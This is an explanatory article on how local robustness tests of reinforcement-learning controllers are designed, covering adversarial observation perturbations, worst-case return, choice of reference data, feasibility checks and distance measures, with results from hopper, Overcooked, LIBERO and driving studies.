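# Testing learned controllers on perturbed reference data: how the tests are designed and what they show

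## What a local robustness test of a learned controller is

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical score for the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used this method to train robot controllers and programs that play Go and video games. A local robustness test is run on a controller after training. The tester takes situations that the controller already handles, changes each one by no more than a set distance, and measures how the controller performs on the changed versions. The test is called local because a pass is evidence only about situations close to the chosen ones.

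### How reinforcement learning yields a controller

An agent and an environment act on each other in a loop. OpenAI's primer *Part 1* defines the *state* as a complete description of the environment at one moment and an *observation* as a partial description, which is often all that the agent receives. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number for how good that state is. The *policy*, here also called the controller, is the function that maps observations to actions, and it is usually a neural network. One complete run is an *episode*, or rollout, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Many authors discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

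A standard example is a simulated one-legged robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and a motor at each of its three joints. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the official description of this environment, the policy receives eleven numbers (the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities) every 0.008 seconds and returns three torques, each between −1 and 1. At each step the robot earns one point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The episode ends when the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about eleven degrees. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

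The loop makes such a controller harder to test than an image classifier. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph a classifier receives, but a controller's error changes its next observation. If the hopper's policy applies a slightly wrong torque on landing, the torso leans, and the policy must then act from a posture that may never have occurred in training.

Most of the evidence on robustness starts from policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a while, then shifts it towards the actions that turned out better than average. Its objective clips the benefit of each shift, which removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one update (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO is not designed for robustness, so it serves as a baseline. After training, the tester freezes the network, which becomes the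 candidate policy. Its score without perturbation is its nominal performance.

### Why a high score is not enough

In 2017 two groups showed independently that a policy can score well and still be very fragile. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested the best-performing policies for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms. Before each frame reached the policy, they brightened or darkened every pixel by the same tiny amount, choosing for each pixel the direction that made the policy's preferred action less likely. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the return by half or more in many cases. All three training algorithms produced vulnerable policies. Perturbations computed against one policy also damaged other policies trained for the same game, though less severely, so the attacker did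 not need access to the target network.

An ordinary image stores brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on that scale, so a change of 0.001 is lost in rounding. The experiment therefore exposed a defect in the learned function but gives little evidence of how often a real screen or camera would trigger it. It did show that good performance on the original inputs does not guarantee good performance on perturbed ones, even when no person could tell the two apart.

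Recent work on robots finds the same gap with coarser disturbances. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. They succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of undisturbed trials and in about 40 to 63 per cent of disturbed ones. The ranking also changed. One model scored a point below another on undisturbed trials (94 against 95 per cent) but almost nine points above it on disturbed ones. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) likewise concluded that rank on undisturbed tasks is not a reliable proxy for robustness. Disturbances such as blocked views and moved cameras differ from small numerical changes within a bound, but these results are also evidence against choosing a controller by its score on undisturbed trials.

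### The perturbation set and the quantity under test

*Reference data* are the states, starting conditions, input series or scenarios from which the tester makes test cases. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a reference item, to the policy's observations or actions, or to the system the policy controls. The *distance bound*, ε, is the largest change the test allows, in a stated measure of distance. An item's *perturbation set* contains all versions of it within that bound.

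Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Around each state s they draw the set

B(s) = { ŝ : no component of ŝ differs from the same component of s by more than ε }

and allow the policy's observation to be any member of it. The true state stays as it was. Their illustration is a car with an error in its GPS reading: the planner acts on the wrong position while the car remains where it is, and the route leads into a wall. For the hopper they set ε to 0.075 on normalised observations, so all eleven numbers may be wrong at once, each by up to 0.075. A policy is *locally robust* if its behaviour stays acceptable throughout the perturbation sets around the reference data.

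The usual score is the expected return, the average over everything that is random in the environment and in the policy:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards in order. Now let an *adversary* ν replace each state s by some ν(s) in B(s) before the policy acts, and write π_ν for the policy that acts on these replaced observations. The target of the test is the lowest value that any permitted adversary can force:

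J_worst(π, ε) = min J(π_ν), over all ν that stay inside B(s) at every state

Some papers report the loss instead. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026), for example, uses the largest value of J(π) − J(π_ν), which gives the same information once the nominal return is known.

The minimum is over whole courses of events, and the most harmful change at a given step need not be the one that costs most at that step. Zhang and colleagues express this as a recursion for V(s), the worst-case return from state s onwards:

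V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

The bracket holds the immediate reward R plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state s′. The sums average this over the possible next states and the actions the policy might choose. The policy chooses its action based on the false observation ŝ, but the transition probability p depends on the true state s. The minimum then selects the false observation that makes this average lowest. For a fixed policy, applying this rule repeatedly converges to the exact worst-case value if the tester knows the transition probabilities and the problem is small enough to compute.

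*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example solved in this way. An agent crosses a grid towards a target while avoiding traps. Its policy is an exactly computed table, not a neural network, and it always reaches the target without interference. An adversary that can report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one repeatedly steers it into a trap. A policy can therefore be weak because its normal route leaves no room for error, as well as because a neural network overreacts to small input changes. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes two routes home that earn the same reward when there is no attack, although one runs close to a bomb. The two policies have the same J(π) but different values of J_worst.

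### The test in six steps

The hopper experiment of 2020 shows how the parts fit together.

1. Pick the reference data. In this case they are the states that the robot passes through during 50 episodes.
2. Pick what to perturb. Zhang and colleagues changed the observations and left the robot, its motors and the ground alone.
3. Fix the distance and the bound. They limited the change in each normalised component to 0.075.
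4. Fix the score. They used the total reward of an episode, averaged over the 50 episodes.
5. Generate the cases and run them. They ran the policy without perturbation, with random noise, and against four algorithms that search for damaging perturbations.
6. Decide. Their purpose was to compare training methods, so they needed no pass mark. A test for acceptance needs one, and the tester should write it down before seeing any results.

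In this design, the perturbation set surrounds the robot's current state at every step, even when earlier perturbations led to that state. In a test of starting conditions, the tester changes the initial state and then lets the episode run undisturbed. Two tests reported with the same ε can therefore differ greatly in severity.

### Three kinds of result

Zhang and colleagues tested one frozen PPO policy on the hopper. Its average return was 3,168 without perturbation, 2,915 with random noise inside the bound, and 734 under the strongest search within the same bound. A robot that stood still for the full eight seconds would collect about 1,000 points, so at 734 the hopper was either falling early or moving backwards.

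The 2,915 is an average over random perturbations, so it estimates what happens when errors have no pattern. That may be the right thing to measure for some sensors, but it is almost useless as evidence about the worst case, because random errors in eleven numbers seldom line up in the harmful direction, and hardly ever do so for many steps in a row. *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) had already reported this in Pong, where random noise of up to 0.02 did little harm and far smaller computed perturbations succeeded.

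The 734 is the worst case the search found, so the true worst case is at least that bad and may be worse. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a PPO policy for the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, which scored 5,687 when undisturbed. The strongest earlier search reduced the score to 268. A newer search, which trains a second network to choose the perturbations, reduced it to −872 with the same policy and the same bound, and the robot ran the wrong way. A poor search can even lower the score less than random noise does. In the same comparison, one older search left the PPO policy for the two-legged Walker2d robot with 3,424 points, while random noise reduced it to 3,007.

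A proved bound, or certificate, comes from the other side. It is a mathematical statement that holds for every perturbation in the set, under stated assumptions. Where it concerns the return, the three quantities stand in a fixed order:

proved lower bound ≤ true J_worst ≤ lowest J found by search

The gap between the failures a search can find and the robustness a proof can establish is what the tester does not know, and it can be wide. Zhang and colleagues trained one Pong policy to resist perturbations, and it kept the maximum score of 21 under their search. However, they could not prove for any of its actions that every perturbation within the bound would leave the action unchanged. The policy may be safe in a way that the method cannot prove, or a better search may break it.

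### Testing a finished policy and training a robust one

A test leaves the policy unchanged, whereas robust training looks for a policy whose worst case is as good as possible. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) states the training aim as a max-min problem: choose π to maximise the lowest J that an adversary within the bound can force. Both tasks use J and ε, but they differ mathematically. A fixed policy always has a worst case. For the training problem, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that, among the usual policies that act on the current observation alone, there may be none that is best in every state at once.

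The obvious recipe for robust training, which is to perturb the observations while PPO learns, can also fail outright. When they did this in half of the training steps, the resulting hopper policy scored 174 with no perturbation at all. Three more careful variants of PPO supply many of the policies in later evidence:

- SA-PPO (state-adversarial PPO), from the 2020 paper, adds a penalty for the largest change in action that any observation within B(s) can cause.
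- ATLA-PPO (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper, trains the policy and an adversary network in turn, each against the current version of the other.
- WocaR-PPO (worst-case-aware robust PPO), from Liang and colleagues, estimates the policy's worst-case return directly and trains the policy to raise it, without training an adversary.

None of these labels can stand in for a test. Chen and colleagues froze policies of all four kinds, with four training seeds for each, and measured them on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With ε at 0.15 they obtained these discounted returns:

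| Policy | No perturbation | Random noise | Strongest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 368.3 | 100.3 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 351.2 | 339.7 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 339.6 | 173.8 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 326.7 | 300.9 |

Ordinary PPO has the highest figure in the first two columns and the lowest in the last. Its lead over SA-PPO under random noise is smaller than the spread of the results, so a tester who relied on that column could hardly separate the two and would have had no reason to reject PPO. ATLA-PPO lost half of its return under search despite its robust training. Robust training may also fit a policy too closely to the adversary it trained with. Liang and colleagues suspected that this had happened with a later relative of ATLA-PPO, which had taught a two-legged robot to hop on one leg.

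Published figures of this kind often describe a training method more than any single controller. Training is random, so the same algorithm yields a different policy with a different seed. For that reason, Zhang and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, trained 21 agents for each setting, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. Half of the agents were no more robust than the one reported, and someone testing a single frozen policy cannot tell from the table whether it is more or less robust than that agent.

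## Choosing the reference data and what to perturb

A local test provides evidence only about behaviour near its reference data, so the choice of data largely determines what the test can show. Fifty undisturbed episodes of the hopper yield thousands of states, but most come from a steady hop. A policy can pass a test built on those states and still be unable to recover from a stumble. The tester also has to choose whether to perturb the sensor readings, the robot, its motors or the ground.

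### Where reference data come from

The easiest reference data to collect are the states the policy visited in training or visits when the tester runs it without perturbations. These states are all reachable, and they show which states the policy visits most often. They leave out states the policy has learned to avoid, including many in which it might fail.

Operating logs come from a real system, usually one run by another controller. In buildings, that controller is typically a fixed sequence of if-then rules, according to Climate Change AI's *Using Reinforcement Learning to Improve Energy Management for Grid-Interactive Buildings* (2023). The weather in such a log would have been the same under any controller, so it makes a good test input. But the battery charge recorded at three in the afternoon resulted from the old controller's decisions, and a learned controller may never bring the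 battery to that level at that hour.

Logs also consist mostly of routine operation. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that benchmarks built on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, contain too many simple scenes such as driving straight ahead. A log may also cover only a small area. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes how to turn a recorded drive into a simulation in which a controller can steer for itself, but its preliminary validation used only one 450-metre street in Munich.

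Some datasets that look like recorded logs are partly synthetic. *CityLearn* (2020) presents a simulator for energy controllers with data for nine buildings, five of them residential. For those five, its developers trained neural networks on household data from Austin, used them to generate appliance-use profiles, and fed the profiles into EnergyPlus, a program that simulates the physics of buildings. A tester should find out which columns of a dataset contain measurements and which contain model output.

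Many benchmarks come with released starting states, so different groups can test different policies on identical cases. LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for robot arms, has 50 starting states per task (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026, *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*). However, developers can tune their policies on public states. Several recent policies also succeed in about 95 per cent of undisturbed LIBERO trials, which leaves little room to tell them apart. In addition, a starting state fixes only the beginning of an episode, and the policy determines much of what follows.

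The remaining option is to generate data for the test. In *Assessing Building Control Performance Using Physics-Based Simulation Models and Deep Generative Networks*, Chakrabarty, Vanfretti and colleagues (2024) say that designers often assess building controllers on a few handcrafted scenarios, and they propose networks that learn such things as the heat given off by occupants. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), policies trained on measured data performed about as well, without retraining, on a synthetic EnergyPlus dataset covering several seasons and sites. This is an encouraging result for generalisation, but the paper does not state how far the synthetic data was from the measured data. The similar performance could also mean that the synthetic buildings were no harder to run.

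### Why training data flatter the candidate

Training raises the return in the situations that occur during training, so a score on those situations partly measures how well the training algorithm worked. Wang and Liu (2025) give some direct evidence of this in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*. They tested agents that play Overcooked, a cooking game, in kitchens where up to three things were out of place. In one set of tests they drew the changes at random, and in another they first removed the changes that often came up in the agents' normal play. The remaining, less familiar changes reduced the agents' performance more.

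Training data can end up in a test in less obvious ways. If the developers saved twenty versions of a policy and kept the one that did best on some dataset, they have already used that dataset to choose the policy being tested. Splitting a log by hour doesn't keep the test separate from training either, because two o'clock and three o'clock on the same day are nearly the same case. Holding out whole weeks, buildings or routes is safer.

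### Generated records of building use

Three studies make new data from old in quite different ways. *Using generative adversarial networks to evaluate robustness of reinforcement learning agents against uncertainties* (Khayatian, Nagy and Bollinger, 2021) deals with building energy. According to their announcement at the University of Texas at Austin, the aim was to create a new dataset from past data for judging the robustness of agents.

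A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator learns to tell them from genuine ones. Training continues until the generator's output is hard to distinguish from genuine records. Ecosyste.ms' *seer*, a catalogue entry for Khayatian's program, lists three training inputs: 24-hour profiles of building performance, a description of the weather, and yes-or-no markers for how the building is operated. After training, a tester can fix the weather and the operation and generate as many daily profiles as needed. A controller that handles one recorded hot working day can then be tested on many versions of that day.

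The method is meant to produce realistic records, but it doesn't keep them close to a particular recorded day. For a local test, the tester must still measure how far each generated day is from its recorded counterpart and discard those beyond ε. *Synthesizing Building Operation Data with Generative Models* (Salatiello, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes generators of this kind as learning the distribution of the original data. They therefore mostly produce ordinary days, and a heatwave that is missing from the log will probably be missing from the generated data too. Khayatian's program also learned from the CityLearn data, so a controller trained on the same data would be tested on variations of its own training set.

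### Starting the agent near danger

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues applied a software testing method to agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. They needed no log because a search program produced the reference data by playing the game itself.

The program tries actions one after another, backtracking whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it finds a sequence that completes the task. This sequence is the reference trace. The points on the trace where the program had to backtrack are of special interest. Tappler and colleagues call a state *bad* if every policy that starts there is certain to end in an unsafe state, and a *boundary state* if it is not bad but some action can lead from it to a bad state.

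Because the game has random elements, the program must repeat each action to see its possible results. If the rarest result has probability p, the number of repetitions needed to see it with confidence c is

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and c = 0.9 this gives 22. Tappler and colleagues treat this as 90 per cent confidence that the search visits any reachable state, which is too high because the formula covers only one result of one action. If the search depends on seeing ten such results, the chance of seeing all ten is about 35 per cent.

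The test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent for a fixed number of steps. The agent fails if it reaches an unsafe state in that time. Two variants also test situations near the boundary state. One hands over control a few steps earlier or later on the reference trace. The other goes back k steps and tries every sequence of k actions before handing over, so with four possible actions and k = 3, each boundary state gives 64 cases. Distance in these tests is counted in time steps or substituted actions, and every case is reachable because the tester gets there by taking actions in the environment.

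A weakness of the variant with substituted actions is that the agent can fail because the game was already lost when it took over. The validity rule discards a case if the replayed actions consistently end the game by themselves, but it keeps a case in which the game is still running and can no longer be saved, such as when a character is in mid-fall over a pit.

The tester measures the agent's performance against a second set of traces. A genetic algorithm produces these by starting from the reference trace, repeatedly altering and recombining action sequences, and favouring those that earn high rewards and visit many different states. The tester places the agent at points along these traces and compares its average reward from there with the average reward for continuing the trace. This helps show whether a low score in an unfamiliar state reflects a weak policy or a state with little reward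 left to earn.

### Rendered views beside a recorded route

Cao and colleagues dealt with a problem specific to recordings, which is that a driving log only contains views from the route the human driver took. If a planner (the program that decides where the car goes) steers the car half a metre to the left of that route, the log has no image from the new position.

Their method has two stages. The planner receives a recorded view and returns a four-second trajectory, and a simple simulation moves the car along it, with other vehicles reacting by fixed rules. This gives a score s₁ and an endpoint x̂. The planner then receives synthetic views from a grid of starting points around the place that the human driver had reached after four seconds. The points lie every 0.5 metres across the road, up to 2 metres to each side, and every 5 metres along it, over the range that a car could reach by braking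 or accelerating at 4 m/s². The planner plans again from each point i, at position xᵢ, and receives a score s₂ᵢ. The final score is

s = s₁ · Σᵢ ŵᵢ s₂ᵢ, with ŵᵢ proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

The weights ŵᵢ add up to one, and a starting point near the planner's own endpoint counts for much more than one far away. Failing at a starting point far from where the planner was heading therefore lowers its score only a little.

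Cao and colleagues checked the method by scoring 83 planners with both it and nuPlan, an established closed-loop simulator. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89 (R² = 0.8). Without the synthetic second stage, the correlation was 0.83 (R² = 0.7). Planners had to act an average of 13 times per scene, compared with 80 in nuPlan. With a quarter of the synthetic views, the correlation stayed above 0.85.

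These figures support how the starting points were placed and weighted, but they are not evidence about the images, because the planners in this comparison received the true positions of everything around them and did not use cameras. The comparison was also with another simulator, and Cao and colleagues do not claim a correlation with real driving.

The weighting is also very narrow. With σ² at its default of 0.1 and positions in metres, a point half a metre from the planner's endpoint has a raw weight of 0.29, and a point one metre away has 0.007. Since the points are 5 metres apart along the road, two or three neighbouring points usually get most of the weight. This holds even when the planner's endpoint is 2 metres from the nearest point, because the weights always add up to one. Testers who use this scheme should report the distance from the endpoint to the nearest point alongside the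 score.

### Where a perturbation can enter

Once the reference data are in place, the tester decides at which point in the loop between policy and environment to make the change.

| Entry point | What the tester changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The reading that the policy receives | The hopper's sensor reports the torso 2 cm too high |
| True state or starting state | The situation itself, which the policy then observes correctly | The hopper starts with its torso leaning by 3 degrees |
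| Action | The command on its way to the motor | The knee motor delivers 95 per cent of the requested torque |
| Dynamics | The rule that turns a state and an action into the next state | The floor is more slippery than in training |
| Timing | The delay between measurement, decision and movement | Each reading arrives one step, or 0.008 seconds, late |
| Task or scene | The instruction, the goal or the surroundings | A robot arm receives the same instruction in different words |

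*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also lists changes to the reward, but these affect only the score of a finished controller, because its frozen policy no longer learns from rewards.

The same physical fault can fit more than one row. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats errors in a model of the world as extra forces, so higher friction becomes an additional force at the points of contact. This helps when a simulator can apply forces but has no setting for friction. The substitution needs care because an adversary can choose a force in any direction, while real friction always opposes the motion.

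When a policy acts on images, where testers apply the perturbation also affects what they can conclude from a failure. The network may have extracted the wrong information from the image, or it may have extracted the right information but not learned a good response. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) separate these two causes and measure how well policies withstand perturbed state transitions.

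### A false reading or a changed world

Most of the work on local robustness perturbs the observation and leaves the true state alone, as in the state-adversarial formulation that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. With sₜ for the true state and ν(sₜ) for the false one, each step is

aₜ ~ π( · | ν(sₜ) ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ )

Wang and Liu change the world instead. They replace the starting state s₀ with another state ŝ₀ at a distance D(s₀, ŝ₀) of no more than ε, and from then on they leave everything alone:

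aₜ ~ π( · | sₜ ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ ),  starting from ŝ₀

A policy can fail the two tests for different reasons. Under a false reading, even an ideal policy may do badly because it lacks the information it needs. For example, if the car's measured position is off by a metre and the road is narrow, no planner that relies on that position alone is guaranteed to stay on the road. After a change to the starting state, the policy still receives accurate readings, so if the task is still possible and the policy fails, it lacked the ability to handle that situation.

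In the Overcooked experiments, D is the smallest number of single changes that turn one kitchen into the other. A single change puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or puts onions into an empty pot. With ε = 3, Wang and Liu tried random changes and changes that an algorithm had picked to disrupt the agent. They compared agents with ordinary training, agents trained with a method called RADIAL to resist small errors in observations, and agents trained with their own method, BAT, which includes practice in altered kitchens. Averaged over six kitchen layouts, the scores were:

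| Training | Standard kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (self-play) | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| BAT, from self-play | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random changes alone reduced the ordinary agents' score by 88 per cent, while random noise in the hopper's observations had reduced its score by 8 per cent. The tasks and bounds differ too much for a direct comparison, but the larger drop shows that random perturbations are not always mild. A misplaced onion stays where it is until someone moves it, whereas independent errors in successive readings tend to cancel out over time.

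RADIAL helped a little but greatly lowered the score in the standard kitchen. Measuring robustness to false readings was therefore a poor substitute for testing with a changed starting state. BAT's figures look best, but they probably overstate its performance because it was trained on the same kinds of change that the test used.

### Whether a perturbed case could occur

Changing numbers in a record can produce a case that would never occur in a real system. A perturbed true state must be one that the system could reach, but a perturbed observation only has to be a reading that the faulty sensor could give, even if it describes an impossible posture.

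Suppose a building has a 10 kWh battery with a charger that delivers at most 5 kW, and the logged charge is 4 kWh at one o'clock and 5 kWh at two. A tester who shifts each value independently by up to 3 kWh could get 1 kWh and 8 kWh. Both values are within the battery's capacity, so they pass a range check, but rising from one to the other in an hour would take 7 kW, more than the charger can deliver. The tester can avoid this by perturbing only the initial charge and letting the simulator compute the later values.

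The tester should also preserve the links between variables. If the tester raises the outdoor temperature by 4 degrees but leaves the demand for cooling unchanged, the record describes a building that does not respond to heat. The controller may fail on that record, but we can't learn from the failure how it would perform on hot days. The tester should change the cause and recompute its effects. Without a simulator, the tester can at least compare the perturbed records with real ones. ORNL's *Data Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* describes synthetic building data designed to preserve both the distribution of each feature and the way the data develop over time. A tester can check for both by comparing the spread of each variable, the correlations between variables and the size of the hourly changes in the perturbed and real records.

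Cao and colleagues built such checks into their pipeline. They gave each synthetic starting point a heading and a motion history from a real human drive, discarding candidate histories that differed from the original driver's by more than 1 m/s in speed, 1 m/s² in acceleration or 20 degrees in heading. They also removed points at which the car would already be colliding, off the road, on the wrong side or running a red light, and dropped any scene with fewer than five points left. This filtering leaves no cases that start off the road, although a planner that leaves the road will need to get back onto it. The tester should therefore report how many cases each filter removed, and why.

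Synthetic images need a separate check because a policy may be reacting to flaws in the rendering. *GSAVS* (2024), which describes a driving simulator built with a similar rendering technique, warns that views far from the recorded viewpoint are unreliable. Cao and colleagues ran a control with a camera-based planner. Its driving score was 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on synthetic images of the same views, and 44.2 on synthetic images from the displaced starting points. A separate measure of how well the planner recognised roads and vehicles fell from 46.0 on real images to 37.6 on synthetic ones, and only slightly further, to 36.9, at the displaced points. The rendering therefore impaired the planner's perception, but most of the loss in driving score came with the displacement.

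The perturbed task must also be possible to complete. The simplest way to show this is with another controller that succeeds, even if it is slow or has information that the candidate lacks. BAT averaged 249 under random changes, which shows that many of the altered kitchens were playable, so the ordinary agents' average of 46 was mostly due to the agents themselves. The varied traces in Super Mario Bros. serve the same purpose.

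### Freezing the evaluation set

All these choices require judgement and are hard to make neutrally once the tester knows the scores. When a candidate fails on an odd-looking case, the tester may be tempted to call the case unrealistic and remove it, without examining the odd-looking cases that the candidate passed. The tester should therefore apply the feasibility checks and finalize the list of cases before running any candidate on them.

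To compare robot policies, Sawada and Kasahara randomly drew 10 of the 50 starting states for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks and assigned each state a prepared perturbation of each kind. They did this once, before evaluating any policy, and used the same assignment for all of them. The policies could therefore be compared case by case, and none could score higher by drawing easier cases. Cao and colleagues similarly placed their starting points around the human driver's endpoint, because points around each planner's own endpoint would have given every planner a different test.

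A worst-case search cannot use a fixed list of perturbed cases, because it tailors the perturbation to each candidate. The tester can still hold constant the reference items, the bound, the search algorithm and its limit on computing time. Software versions should also be held constant, because Cao and colleagues found that a different version of numpy, a standard numerical library, could be enough to change their scores.

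Repeated use can compromise an evaluation set even if the set is frozen. The CityLearn Challenge of 2020, a competition for energy controllers, gave entrants one dataset for design and another for evaluation. According to *Centralised SAC Deep RL Approach to District Demand Side Management* (2020), entrants could run their agents on the evaluation dataset and receive feedback. Anyone who adjusts a controller in response to that feedback is training on the evaluation data by hand. A tester who expects several rounds of development should keep another set that no one uses until the final candidate is ready.

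## Choosing the distance and the size of the bound

To define a small change, the tester must choose a measure of distance and a bound ε. Published tests often use the same measure and bound as earlier papers. This makes results comparable but does not establish whether the perturbations resemble any error the controller will meet.

### Distances between single readings

Suppose a policy receives two numbers, and a perturbation changes the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. Three common distances give this change three different sizes:

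- L∞ is the largest single change, here 0.4.
- L2 is the straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L1 is the sum of the changes, 0.7.

With ε = 0.4, an L∞ test includes this perturbation, while an L2 or L1 test excludes it. On a graph of two variables, the L∞ set is a square, the L2 set is a circle inside the square, and the L1 set is a diamond inside the circle. Under L∞, every reading can be wrong by the full ε at once. Under L2 and L1, a larger error in one reading reduces the error allowed in the others. This restriction is hard to defend for separate sensors, because a large error in a thermometer does not limit the error in a power meter.

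The difference between an L∞ bound and an L2 bound grows with the number of variables. If all eleven of the hopper's readings are off by 0.075, the L2 length of the error is 0.25. An L2 bound of 0.075, spread evenly, would allow only 0.023 per reading. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for robustness tests, uses L∞ for policies that pick from a list of actions and L2 for policies that output continuous commands. One of its tasks, a simulated lunar lander with eight readings, comes in both versions. An L∞ bound of 0.05 allows errors with an L2 length of up to 0.14 on this task, so the same ε sets a harder test for the policy that picks from a list than for the one that outputs continuous commands.

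### Putting different units on one scale

All these distances compare or add numbers, which makes sense only if the numbers share a scale. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single ε suits images, because all pixels have the same range, but not a list of positions, angles and torques. They give each variable its own limit εᵢ and divide each change by that limit before measuring it:

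B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ (ŝ₁ − s₁)/ε₁, … , (ŝₙ − sₙ)/εₙ ‖ ≤ 1 }

With L∞, this means that each reading stays within its own limit. A variable that the policy knows exactly gets a limit of zero.

Suppose a building controller reads a room temperature of 21 °C and a power demand of 4,000 W, and the same ε applies to both. An ε of 0.3 allows a plausible temperature error but only a negligible power error of 0.3 W. An ε of 40 is plausible for the power meter but also allows a temperature reading of 61 °C. Recording the power in kilowatts does not help, because an ε of 0.3 then allows an error of 300 W.

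The limits can come from each variable's range in a log, its spread, or its sensor's error. The table applies each of these options to the two readings, using invented but ordinary figures.

| Basis for the limits | Temperature | Power | Does it allow an error of 0.2 °C and 100 W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the logged range (15 to 30 °C, 0 to 10,000 W) | 0.75 °C | 500 W | Yes |
| 10% of the logged standard deviation (1.5 °C, 2,000 W) | 0.15 °C | 200 W | No, because of the temperature |
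| Sensor error | 0.3 °C | 40 W | No, because of the power |

The range depends on the two most extreme records, so one faulty entry can widen the limit for the whole test. The spread gives a tight limit to any variable that seldom changes, even if its sensor drifts badly. Sensor error is the most direct basis, but it leaves out errors from other sources, such as mounting a thermometer in direct sunlight. None of the three accounts for correlations between errors. A fault in a shared power supply may push two readings up together, but per-variable limits allow every combination of errors equally.

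Many tests on simulated robots implicitly scale the bound by each variable's spread. The hopper's bound of 0.075 applies to normalised readings, and training programs usually normalise by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. On that scale, 0.075 is 7.5 per cent of a standard deviation. Both statistics come from the states visited during a policy's training, so the same ε may represent different physical errors for different policies. A tester who compares policies should set the errors in metres and radians, then convert them with each policy's own normalisation constants.

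Units also affect the algorithms that search for harmful perturbations. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues note in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* that changing every variable by the same numerical amount causes scaling problems when the variables are different physical quantities. Their algorithm instead changes each variable in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which a loss function changes with that variable. The size of the physical perturbation still depends on the units. If the tester converts a variable from watts to kilowatts, its gradient becomes a thousand times larger and each unit represents a thousand times more power, so the physical perturbation becomes a million times larger. Dividing every variable by its own limit before the search avoids this problem.

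Changes to masses, friction coefficients and similar quantities are best measured as ratios. Mandlekar and colleagues let such parameters vary from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal value, which treats half the mass and one and a half times the mass as equally far from normal. By ratio, half the mass is as far from normal as double the mass. *RobustRLlib* draws some of its multipliers on a logarithmic scale for this reason.

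### Distances between time series and between datasets

When the reference item is a series, such as a day of electricity demand, the tester can apply L∞ hour by hour, but this ignores how the errors are arranged in time. If a demand forecast is 0.3 kW too low all day, the error adds up to 7.2 kWh, most of the capacity of a 10 kWh battery. If it is 0.3 kW too low and too high in alternate hours, the L∞ distance is still 0.3 kW, but the errors cancel. A bound on a series therefore needs a rule for how errors may persist. Each perturbation in *RobustRLlib* has such a rule, under which the program redraws the error at every step, holds it for an episode or keeps it fixed. A tester can also limit the daily sum of the error, or its change from one hour to the next.

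L2 distance can overstate shifts in time. If demand over five hours is 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 kW and the peak arrives an hour late, the L2 distance from the original is 5.7. If the peak disappears, the distance is only 4, although most people would call the late peak the smaller change. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the two series until they match as well as possible, which puts the late peak at a distance of zero. Ignoring the delay is a serious omission if the price of electricity rises in that hour. Implementations usually let the tester cap the shift, and the cap is then part of the bound.

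For whole datasets, a common choice is the Wasserstein distance. For two datasets of equal size it is

W₁ = the smallest average distance between paired items, over all ways of pairing them one to one

and the general definition extends this to any two probability distributions. Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, use it on a policy's actions, to express how far a false reading shifts the probabilities of different commands.

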